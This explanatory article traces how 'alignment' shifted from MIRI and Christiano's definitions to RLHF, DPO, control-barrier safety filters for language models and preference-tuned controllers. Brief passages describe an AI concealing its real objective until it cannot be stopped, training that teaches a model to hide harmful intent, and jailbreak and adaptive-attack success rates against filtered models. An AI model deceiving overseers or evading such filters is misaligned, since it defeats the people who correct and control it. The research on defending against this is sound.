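# How engineering fields outside AI safety changed the meaning of "alignment"

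## What alignment meant before 2022, and how language-model training changed the word

In artificial intelligence, alignment is agreement between an AI system and some standard, which may be its operator's instructions, its users' preferences, or human values in general. The system may be anything from a chatbot to a hypothetical machine far more capable than people. Researchers who worried about such hypothetical machines brought the word into use around 2014. By 2022 it had also become the name of a step in training language models. After that, control engineers, vehicle developers, roboticists and researchers writing in languages other than English began using the phrase "aligning with human values" for their own systems.

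Whether these fields redefined "alignment" depends on what it meant before they adopted it. Uses of the word can be compared on four points: which system has to agree with a standard, what that standard is, how people measure success, and which part of the earlier meaning is missing. A new use is a narrowing if it covers only part of what the earlier use covered, and a shift if it concerns a different system or standard. The earlier use is hard to define because AI safety researchers were using the word in several senses before anyone outside their field adopted it.

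### From Wiener's warning to a named problem

People worried about losing control of machines before they called the problem "alignment". Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured on the problem in Chicago in December 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with checkers programs that learned from the record of their past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that a maker can lose effective control of a machine that is still worse than people at most other things.

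Wiener thought a machine was dangerous when people described their purpose to it incompletely and it acted too fast for them to correct it. Each condition makes the other worse, since someone who can watch and stop a machine can also repair a badly stated purpose. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that had learned to fight from war games might win on points but sacrifice national survival. Wiener therefore warned, in a line that later writers on alignment often quote, that the purpose put into the machine had better be the one people really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

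Wiener never used the word "alignment" in the article, and part of his argument belongs to control engineering. He pointed out that the power to stop a machine is useless if the operator does not learn in time that it needs stopping. He compared this to a patient whose muscles work but send back no information about their position, and who so cannot stand up. Control engineers who write about alignment today are returning to a problem posed by Wiener, himself a theorist of feedback.

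The word "alignment" came into use in AI safety in 2014. Until then, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI, had used the term "Friendly AI". According to a recollection in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used that name on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), on 23 December. The agenda reserved the word "aligned" for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals".

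Soares and Fallenstein split the work under that definition into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. They wanted a theoretical explanation of why a system would go on behaving well outside its tests, because they considered good behaviour in trials insufficient. Their example was a genetic algorithm tasked with producing an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Nobody could measure alignment in this sense in 2014, because the kind of system they were writing about did not exist.

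Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used "value alignment" in a slightly different sense. In a short essay for the website Edge, he observed that AI researchers treat the utility function, the numerical score that a machine maximizes, as somebody else's responsibility. A machine can be excellent at maximizing its score and still make terrible decisions if the score does not match human values. One remedy Russell proposed was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function from their behavior. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee, without acquiring a desire for coffee itself.

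Russell gave two reasons for this research. One was the possibility of catastrophe. The other, "much more immediate", was that domestic robots and self-driving cars would have to share a good deal of the human value system. The word "alignment" was therefore meant to cover these machines from early on. If roboticists and car developers changed its meaning, they more likely did so by changing the standard or the way of measuring success than by applying the word to new kinds of machines.

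MIRI deliberately dropped "value" from the phrase because, according to the same forum recollection, it did not want readers to think that learning values was the whole problem, which also included reliability and tolerance of error. It is unclear who came up with the name. According to the MIRI recollection, Russell suggested it, but another participant in the thread asked Russell at an event and heard that he had not coined it.

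Sources date the term to 2014 or 2016 depending on which phrase they mean. In 2014, MIRI's agenda used the adjective "aligned", and Russell used the phrase "the value alignment problem", which *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum post with a timeline of the term, traces to an essay from November of that year. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the noun phrase "AI alignment", as the name of a research field, to 2016 and cites three works from that year. One is MIRI's second agenda, in which Taylor and colleagues (2016) turned from theoretical agents to "aligning advanced ML [machine learning] systems". The name then spread quickly. The forum timeline lists a newsletter in April 2018, the Alignment Forum in July 2018, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020.

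### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, published in April 2018. He called an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. Suppose the system buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Teaching it more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

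This definition excludes some problems that other researchers had included. Working out which goals are good for humanity is a separate problem. So is confining an AI system to a secure environment where it can do no harm, because confinement does not change what the system is trying to do. A component that intercepts harmful outputs would be excluded for the same reason. Christiano conceded that the definition was imprecise, since nobody knew quite how to attribute a motive to a machine-learning system. The motive cannot be assumed to match the training objective, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness but most people do not spend their lives maximizing it.

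In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this idea. The qualifier was useful because "alignment" alone had no settled meaning. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018), a survey of the literature, found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained some following.

A competing definition from the same year had more influence on what happened next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Christiano's definition required an agent to be "trying", while this one required it to understand what its user intends and to achieve it robustly, which makes competence part of alignment. The system that comes home with apples is therefore aligned by Christiano's definition but misaligned by this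 one.

### How alignment became a training stage

OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had learned to continue text. It did not reliably follow instructions, because a plausible continuation of a question is often another question. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on human judgements and named the result InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they presented this fine-tuning as a way of "aligning language models". They took from Leike and colleagues the idea that an aligned model should act in accordance with the user's intention.

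Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model against a reward function fitted to human judgements. The model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. The developers then have it produce several answers to the same prompt and ask people, called labelers, which answer is better. Each of these judgements is called a pairwise preference.

Next comes a second neural network, the reward model, which assigns a number r to every answer. The developers assume that the reward gap between two answers, a and b, determines how likely a labeler is to prefer a:

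P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If a has reward 2 and b has reward 1, the gap is 1, and the probability that a labeler picks a over b is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With no gap it is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If they pick a over b in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap will be near 1.

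The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. The reward model can therefore rank answers, but the comparisons alone don't establish a minimum reward for an acceptable answer. If both answers to a prompt are dangerous, labelers still choose one, and that answer gets the higher reward. This matters wherever engineers need a limit that must hold.

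In the last step the developers train the language model to produce answers with high reward, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. Reward alone would be a poor guide, because the reward model is only trustworthy for answers resembling those that labelers saw, and a model under pressure to score well tends to drift towards odd text that scores highly for bad reasons. So the developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training maximizes the average over answers y of

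r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the odds of a over b about 2.7 times what they were. With β = 0.1, it makes them about 22,000 times what they were. A light penalty thus lets the reward model decide nearly everything.

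Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model by running this solution backwards. If the best model follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best model:

r(a) − r(b) = β · [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]

The rescaling factor is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Developers put the right-hand side into the preference formula and adjust the language model directly until it predicts the labelers' choices. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has so far doubled the probability of a and halved that of b. The bracket then equals log 4, or about 1.39, the implied reward gap is 0.69, and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers a is 67%. If the labelers prefer a more often than that, training pushes the two probabilities further apart. This method uses the same human judgements as RLHF and the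 same assumption about how rewards produce choices, but it doesn't need a separate reward model or the reinforcement-learning loop.

Similar methods soon followed DPO. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists one that optimizes pairwise preferences without presupposing a reward model and another that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output. In describing the second, it uses the phrase "to align the model with human preferences" in passing. Two years after InstructGPT, a paper on another subject could use "align" as an ordinary technical verb for fitting a model to people's judgments.

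The same mathematics works when a and b are movements instead of pieces of text, such as two ways of changing lanes or handing someone a cup. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot or vehicle. Developers can train such a model on pairwise preferences between movements much as they train a chatbot on preferences between answers.

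InstructGPT changed MIRI's 2014 answers to all four questions. The system was an existing language model, whereas Soares and Fallenstein had in mind a future superhuman agent. The standard was the user's intention. Success meant that labelers preferred the outputs, which makes their verdicts a proxy measure, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. This usage no longer included an explanation of why good behaviour would persist outside the tests. It also omitted Christiano's question about what the system is trying to do, since labelers see only outputs.

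Alignment researchers themselves made this change when they attached their field's name to a technique that anyone with a model and a set of comparisons could use. Christiano and Leike, who wrote the two 2018 definitions, both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which credits RLHF to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. An engineer who ran DPO on a driving model in 2024 and reported having "aligned" it was following that precedent.

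### Three senses of one word

By 2026 "alignment" had so many uses that Jha and colleagues proposed sorting them by what is being aligned and what it is being aligned to. This gives three senses, which they call task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance.

| Sense | What is aligned | To what | A failure in this sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The measurable behaviour of an AI system on a task | The developer's intentions | A language model invents a fact |
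| Social judiciousness | An AI system in use, together with its social setting | An outside norm, such as fairness or truthfulness | A recommender system maximizes clicks, as designed, and feeds addiction |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of a highly capable future AI | Any goals that do not lead to a takeover | A system conceals its real objective until people can no longer stop it |

InstructGPT falls under task reliability. Jha and colleagues quote its statement that models whose outputs are untruthful, toxic or unhelpful "are not aligned with their users", and they treat alignment by fine-tuning as one way of getting a system to do its job. They put work on more accurate image descriptions in the same category. Christiano's intent alignment doesn't fit exactly into any category in the table. It is closest to takeover avoidance, because both concern what a system aims at, but its standard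 is the operator's wishes, which may be terrible.

The paper's more contentious claim is that the senses compete. For example, research that reduces a model's tendency to make things up is plain progress on task reliability, and it also helps with social judiciousness, since fewer people receive false information. But someone concerned with takeover avoidance may see a more capable system that better understands its own situation and is therefore better able to deceive its overseers if its goals are bad. Training can also undermine its own purpose, since teaching a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless may leave the harmful behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent.

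Jha and colleagues consider the reply that such conflicts are rare and that most safety work serves all three aims. They grant that some of it does, such as filtering training data. Their case rests on conceptual argument and a handful of illustrations, and they leave it to future experiments to find out how often reducing invented facts makes a model better at scheming, so the size of the conflict is unknown. The distinction holds whatever those experiments find, since a recommender system that does exactly what its developers intended and harms its users is aligned in one sense and misaligned in another.

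### Doing what people want, and wanting to

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a May 2026 essay by a researcher on existential risk from AI, is more critical of how the word changed. It argues that "alignment" originally meant the hard technical problem of making an AI system whose aims agree with a person's so well that the person can safely delegate to it. GPT-3 made a version of that problem practical. The model could already translate. Given a short list of English fruit names with their French equivalents, followed by "Apple", it could be expected to supply "Pomme". Fine-tuning made it act as though it "wanted" to follow an instruction to translate. Researchers who had dismissed the problem now worked on it daily in large language models (LLMs), and they came to use the word to mean "getting LLMs to do what we want", whereas the older meaning, according to the essay, was getting them to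 *want* to do what we want.

On this account, the practical harm is false reassurance. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the skill, and it can succeed while its aims are bad, so its performance is weak evidence about its aims. When a company calls its model well aligned, the essay's author takes this to mean that the model seems aligned to the company's researchers. Showing that it is aligned is a separate problem, which the author calls assurance and considers possibly the harder of the two.

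The history supports about half of the essay's claim. Christiano's 2018 definition was about what an AI tries to do, and preference training does measure something else. But the essay relies on its author's years in the field rather than a count of how researchers used the word, and the earlier texts are less uniform than it suggests. MIRI's phrase "reliably pursues beneficial goals" already required reliability as well as good aims. Leike and colleagues had defined alignment by behaviour in November 2018, more than three years before InstructGPT. Preference training therefore displaced one earlier meaning, the one about motive, and made another existing meaning much better known.

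The essay also separates intent alignment from value alignment, in which a system acts in accordance with human values whether or not anyone has asked it to. A translation app needs only intent alignment. An agent that acts without asking, on a guess about what its owner would want next, needs something closer to value alignment, and a small error in its values could matter much more because the owner may not be able to take control back. Although the essay was written to defend the distinction between wanting and doing, it glosses intent alignment as "the AI behaves as intended". Christiano coined the narrower term for a system that tries to do what its operator wants but may still make mistakes, such as buying the wrong fruit. The essay's gloss therefore describes how the system behaves rather than what it is trying to do.

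## Control engineering: filters that keep generated text within a safety limit

Control engineers make machines, vehicles and industrial processes behave as required by measuring what they do and correcting it. In October 2026, four control engineers published *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), a survey of neural networks. It called the alignment of language models "with human intent" a central challenge and gave two ways to state it as a control problem. One is safety enforcement, which means keeping a system out of forbidden conditions. The other is trajectory tracking, which means making a system follow a prescribed course.

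In both versions the neural network is the plant, the engineers' name for the thing a controller acts on. In a heated room, the plant is the room and its heater, and the state is the temperature. The reference is the temperature set on the thermostat. Feedback is the thermometer reading, which the thermostat compares with the reference before switching the heater on or off. For a language model, the state is the text so far, or the numbers that represent that text inside the network.

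In their survey, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues point out that RLHF already fits this scheme, though its developers did not describe it that way. The language model is the plant, the reward model supplies the feedback, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm uses it to adjust the language model's parameters. But this loop runs only during training, which is expensive, and does not make corrections as the model generates text. They therefore turn to what they call test-time alignment, in which an external controller intervenes during generation without changing the model's parameters.

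Pairwise preferences only rank answers, so RLHF has what engineers call an objective (a quantity to maximize) but no constraint (a limit that must hold). Most of the control work on language models has been an attempt to add a constraint.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, written h, assigns a number to every state of a system. The state is safe when h is at least 0 and unsafe when h is negative. For a car following another car, h could be the distance between them minus the shortest acceptable distance. A safety filter is a component that checks a system's proposed action and changes it when it would lead to a violation. With a barrier function, the filter can intervene early, because it limits how fast h may fall as well as how far. Each step may use up only a set fraction α of what remains:

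h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

In August 2024 two control engineers at Keio University in Japan applied this idea to text in *CBF-LLM*, which they presented as a "control-based framework for aligning large language models" (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024). Their fuller account, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), uses the same condition as above, with γ standing for 1 − α. The state is the text so far, and each step adds one token, which is a word or part of a word.

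Suppose the text so far has h = 0.6 and the filter lets each new word reduce h by at most 30%, so γ is 0.7. The next word must then leave h at 0.42 or higher. If h falls by the full 30% each time, the minimum is 0.294 for the following word and about 0.206 for the one after that. The minimum keeps shrinking but never reaches 0, so a text that starts out safe stays safe, provided that at least one word passes the filter at every step.

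The filter changes the probabilities that the language model gives to possible next words. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and would bring h to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. The filter deletes the first and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The deleted word would have kept the text within the limit, but h would have fallen too far in one step. Miyaoka and Inoue want to exclude such words because such words can give a conversation "a dubious tone" before anything unacceptable appears.

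They also prove that deleting and rescaling in this way changes the model's probabilities as little as the condition permits. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RLHF also uses in its penalty. A high enough reward can outweigh that penalty in RLHF, whereas the filter must meet the limit first and keeps the change small only within it.

### What CBF-LLM did in tests

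Miyaoka and Inoue define aligned text as text the user would find desirable, "meaning that the content is ethical and safe". Their experiment used a simpler standard, a positive tone. An existing classifier gives each text positive, neutral and negative scores that add up to one. The value h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so a text that scores 0.7 positive, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 negative has h = 0.5.

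The engineers took the first five tokens of 50 Reddit comments. They chose openings that the classifier rated positive but that Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, continued in a way that was not positive. With the filter attached, Llama 3 then added up to 30 tokens to each opening, and another language model graded the results. The table gives the average grades without the filter and at four filter settings.

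| Setting | Positiveness | Naturalness | Tokens rejected per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 |
| γ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 |
| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 |

At γ = 1, h may never fall, so each word must leave the text at least as positive as before. Under this constraint, one continuation of "I agree with you on" ended in the hashtags "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". At γ = 0, the filter rejects only words that would make h negative, so it lacks the gradual approach to the limit that distinguishes a barrier function. This setting scored about as well on positiveness as 0.4 and 0.8, so the barrier condition itself contributed little in this small test.

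The grades also suggest that a classifier's verdict can differ greatly from the quality it is meant to measure. The filter keeps the classifier's verdict positive by construction, yet the second model's average grade for positiveness rose only from 0.24 to about 0.37 in most settings. One text that passed the filter was a complaint about having seen far too many 3D games. This may be partly because the classifier was trained on complete texts but applied here to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter checking every word would stop too early.

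They therefore built a version that checks three tokens at a time and compared it with a method that has only an objective. The objective-only method draws several continuations and keeps the one with the highest score. When it drew two at a time, 30% of its texts were not positive, because sometimes both continuations were bad. The barrier filter discards continuations that fail and draws again until enough pass, and none of its texts failed. With five candidates, the objective-only method had no failures either, but it took more than twice as long per token as the filter. A constraint is thus most useful when there are few candidates to choose from.

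### Proofs for an idealized network

CBF-LLM acts after the network has calculated its probabilities. A second group, which included three of the survey's four authors, looked for a way to intervene inside the network. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the tokens influence one another. The numbers for the last token then determine the next word. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proposed adding one token at the front of the prompt and letting a controller change its numbers throughout the network, and attention would carry the effect to the last token.

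Here h is a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's toxicity score for the sentence the next word would produce. The controller cannot change h directly, because h depends on the last token and the controller acts on the first. It affects h the way an accelerator affects a car's position, by changing the speed first. Silvestre and colleagues therefore use a second-order barrier function, which also constrains how fast h changes.

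They prove that there is always a steering action that keeps the score within the threshold if two main conditions hold. First, the classifier's score must respond to small changes in the last token wherever the controller might need to act. Second, changes to the first token must be able to push the last token in any direction. They show that, at any given state of the network, the second condition holds for almost every choice of attention weights.

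The proof applies to an idealized network in which the numbers change continuously, as if depth were time, instead of jumping from layer to layer. It also assumes a smooth classifier, a safe starting state and no limit on how strongly the controller can act. Silvestre and colleagues did not design the controller or run an experiment. Their theorem also does not require the classifier to be right about toxicity. A smooth classifier trained on mislabelled examples could satisfy the conditions as well as an accurate one, and the controller would then enforce the classifier's mistakes.

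An ordinary barrier function also lets h come as close to 0 as the shrinking floors permit, so a small error can be enough to cross the limit. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extended the prefix method so that h stays above a margin ε. They used a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without bound as h falls towards the margin:

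V(h) = log(h / (h − ε))

With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The controller must reduce the penalty towards its value at a chosen target level of h. Singh and colleagues prove that h then never falls below the lower of its starting value and the target. If the target is 0.3, a text that starts at 0.2 stays at 0.2 or above, and one that starts at 0.4 stays at 0.3 or above.

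They state more explicitly than Silvestre and colleagues what such a proof requires. The guarantee for "almost every choice of weights" applies to each state separately, so engineers must still check a particular trained network over the whole region where the filter will operate. The starting text must not be moving towards the limit too quickly. The controller must act continuously, and the force it needs grows without bound near states where the classifier stops responding to small changes.

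Singh and colleagues tested their controller on a network with two tokens, each a point on a circle. They defined "toxicity" as how far the second point had turned from a chosen direction, so the test involved no words. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary barrier function. No run crossed the limit, but 1.3% breached the margin, which should be impossible under the theorem. This is probably because the simulated controller acted in separate steps, whereas the theorem assumes continuous action. Keeping the extra distance also raised the controller's average effort to 56 times that of the ordinary barrier function. Singh and colleagues write that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

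### Barriers learned from examples

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026) has weaker theory but tests its method, BarrierSteer, on real language models. The researchers started with answers labelled safe or unsafe and recorded the model's internal state, meaning the numbers at one layer, as it processed each token. They then trained small neural networks to serve as barrier functions on these states. A safe state should score at least 0 on every barrier, and an unsafe one should score below 0 on at least one. Because the labels apply to whole answers, even the harmless tokens in an unsafe answer count as unsafe.

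As the model generates each token, a formula checks its internal state. If the state is on the wrong side of a barrier, the formula moves it by the smallest amount that satisfies the barrier condition. Each correction takes 2.4 milliseconds on the smallest model. The table shows how often attacks that try to trick a model into harmful answers succeeded without and with BarrierSteer. The "adaptive" attack optimizes its prompts against the defended model.

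| Model | Nine known attacks, without → with | Adaptive attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

The training examples came from the same nine known attacks used in testing, but the harmful requests in the tests were new. The adaptive attack was not used in training, and it still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time. The barriers therefore worked well on new requests but much less reliably against a new kind of attack.

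Barriers for different harms can be combined. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers, each on one category of harmful prompt, and tested them on all 14 categories. The undefended model gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time. With a single barrier the rate averaged 4.7%, and with all 14 combined it was 0.9%.

Stronger correction makes a model less useful. On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. It also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 29% to 77%, and lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even at the lower strength, it scored 13% on a mathematics test, compared with 25% without any defence. The other three models lost less than two points on that test.

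The theorem behind BarrierSteer covers one step at a time and relies on a simple approximation of how the model's internal state moves. Under that approximation, a state inside the safe region stays there, and one outside moves back towards it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee applies to the model's internal states and not strictly to its text. It also depends on whether the learned barriers capture what people meant by "safe".

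### From "safety" to "alignment"

Control engineers were using barrier functions before they called any of this work alignment. Paulo Tabuada, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote a 2017 paper that used them to control safety-critical systems. He contributed to the IEEE Control Systems Society's 2023 roadmap, *Control for Societal-Scale Challenges Roadmap 2030*, in which Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas set out where the field could be useful over the next decade. The terms "alignment" and "human values" do not appear in its preface or chapter headings, but the headings include "Safety for Human-in-the-loop Systems", human-centred control design, and ethics and fairness. Chapter headings are a rough guide to a field's vocabulary, but these show that control engineers were already working on related concerns under other names.

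Control engineers began using the word "alignment" when they applied their methods to language models, but they use it unevenly. In Silvestre and colleagues' 2025 paper on safety and toxicity, the word appears only in the title of Miyaoka and Inoue's preprint. A year later, the survey described the same prefix method under the heading "Safety and Alignment". Tran and colleagues use "alignment" mostly for training methods such as RLHF and call their own work safety. Machine-learning researchers have also adopted barrier control from the engineers. *RBCBF*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses it for what it calls "decoding time safety alignment".

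This work aligns a language model together with its filter or controller. The standard is a limit on a score from a classifier or learned barrier, and success means that the score stays within the limit or, for BarrierSteer, that fewer attacks get through. This standard omits most of what an operator wants from a language model. InstructGPT's developers counted untruthfulness, toxicity and unhelpfulness as misalignment, but the barrier methods address only toxicity, or harm more generally, so a model that answers every question with harmless nonsense stays within the limit.

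This use of "alignment" is narrower than InstructGPT's. It also differs from Christiano's intent alignment, because a filter does not change what the model is trying to do. The survey's definition covers more than the barrier methods it describes. Trajectory tracking could include helpfulness if someone could write down the intended answer as a reference, like the temperature set on a thermostat, but none of these methods has such a reference. They enforce limits on a proxy measure instead.

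The limit can also be unrelated to ethics. Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka's *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* uses CBF-LLM to keep a chatbot on its assigned subject and calls it an alignment method. In their usage, the standard for alignment can be any property that a classifier can score.

Engineers can reply that a narrow standard is worth having because people can check it. Nobody knows how to measure whether a model agrees with human intent, but anyone with the classifier can check whether a text exceeded the limit. The proofs also list their assumptions, so other people can test each one. Singh and colleagues' method can determine before generation starts whether a prompt meets the guarantee's starting conditions. Miyaoka and Inoue add that removing the influence of faulty alignment data from a trained model is difficult, whereas an operator can switch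 off a faulty filter and keep the service running while engineers repair it. The model runs without that protection during the repair.

A margin can also absorb some kinds of classifier error, which is how engineers normally deal with imperfect instruments. The proofs need a smooth classifier, but many real ones are not smooth, so engineers may have to substitute a smooth approximation. Singh and colleagues show that if the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves at least 0.06 on the original.

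That calculation needs a known bound on the error, and none of these papers gives a bound on the difference between a classifier's score and people's judgement of what is toxic or harmful. Miyaoka and Inoue concede that designing h is about as hard as building a good reward model for RLHF. A filter that checks every word addresses Wiener's worry about machines that act too fast for people to correct, but people still have to put the right purpose into the classifier.

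## Control engineering: controllers tuned to an operator's preferences

A safety filter needs a limit, and most controllers also need an objective. For ordinary machines, the objective is often harder to write down. An engineer can look up how much force a motor delivers or how hot a reactor may safely get, but a formula for which of two safe runs the operator would prefer is harder to write. Some control engineers therefore infer the objective from people's comparisons, much as language model developers do, and a few call this alignment.

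### Why the cost function is hard to write

Much of this work concerns model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead and replans at every step. For example, a heating controller might use a model of the room to predict the next hour in ten-minute steps. It picks the lowest-cost sequence of heater settings that stays within its limits, where cost is a number that rises as the predicted behaviour gets worse. It applies only the first setting, then measures the temperature ten minutes later and plans the following hour.

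The classic cost function adds two penalties over the predicted steps:

cost = q · (sum of squared tracking errors) + r · (sum of squared inputs)

The tracking error is the gap between the actual and target temperatures. The input is the heater's power, so the second term represents energy use. No physical law fixes how many degrees of discomfort are worth one unit of energy, so someone has to choose q and r. Because the controller replans at every step, it is hard to predict from these weights how the room will heat up. For a quality such as comfort, there may be no obvious term to put in the formula.

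Engineers can let a computer search for good controller settings, but the search needs a score to optimize. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that automating the search may only move the work from tuning the controller to tuning the score.

Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, ran into this problem in two simulated cases. They found a usable score for a chemical reactor after several rounds of trial and error, but never found one for a car that had to overtake a slower vehicle. They instead had a person compare the latest run with the best one so far, and an algorithm used the answers to choose the next settings to try. Each case took 50 runs and 49 comparisons. The result for the reactor was about as good as with the handmade score. They judged the result for the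 car satisfactory, but they had no score to check this against, and Zhu herself made the comparisons.

Comparisons only rank runs, so in *C-GLISp* (2021), the same three engineers' follow-up on lane-keeping, the person also says whether each run was feasible and satisfactory.

### Fitting a cost function to choices

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) use comparisons to fit the cost function itself. A person looks at pairs of trajectories, which are records of how the machine moved and what inputs it received, and picks the better one in each pair. The method assumes the same link between scores and choices as RLHF, with the sign reversed because a low cost is good. The researchers then fit a function to the choices using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the controller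 uses that function as its cost.

Suppose the cost of a heating run is its tracking error plus w times its energy use. Run A has an error of 4 and uses 10 units of energy, while run B has an error of 9 and uses 3. With w = 1, the costs are 14 and 12, and the formula gives only a 12% chance that the operator prefers A. If the operator chooses A, the fit lowers w. At w = 0.5, the costs are 9 and 10.5, and the chance rises to 82%.

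With only this comparison, the best fit would give energy no weight. If the operator also prefers A to run C, which has an error of 3 but uses 16 units of energy, then w must be above 0.17. The preference for A over B requires w to be below 0.71. Further choices can narrow this range.

Like a reward model, the fitted cost function sets no limits, but in MPC engineers impose limits separately. The controller searches for the trajectory the operator would like best among those that stay within the maximum heater power.

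Krupa and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of three objects joined by springs, in which the controller pushes the outer two to bring all three to rest. Despite the paper's title, no person compared the trajectories. They simulated the operator's choices with a formula hidden from the learning method. In the first test, the formula was a classic cost function. In the second, it ranked runs by how soon they settled, and broke ties in favour of the smaller peak force.

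| Comparisons used for fitting | Test 1: choices predicted | Test 1: average cost (1 = controller using the hidden formula) | Test 2: choices predicted | Test 2: median / longest settling time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 | 83.2% | 10 / 21 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 | 90.6% | 16 / over 30 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 | 93.6% | 9 / 14 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 94.8% | 9 / 17 |
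| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 | 94.2% | 8 / 11 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the first controller performed almost as well as one that used the hidden formula. But its weights often looked quite different from the hidden ones, so the method can reproduce an operator's choices without recovering the reasons for them.

The second test shows that a cost function can predict choices well without producing a good controller. The function fitted to 20 comparisons predicted 90.6% of choices, yet its controller settled more slowly than controllers with random weights. This is probably because the controller searches for whatever trajectory scores best, including kinds not found in the training examples. The method has no equivalent of RLHF's penalty for straying too far from familiar outputs.

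The high scores for random weights also suggest that many comparisons were easy. The paired runs could start from different positions, and a run that starts close to its target looks better under almost any weights. A follow-up by El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, compares only runs with the same starting point, because other comparisons reveal little about how good a run is.

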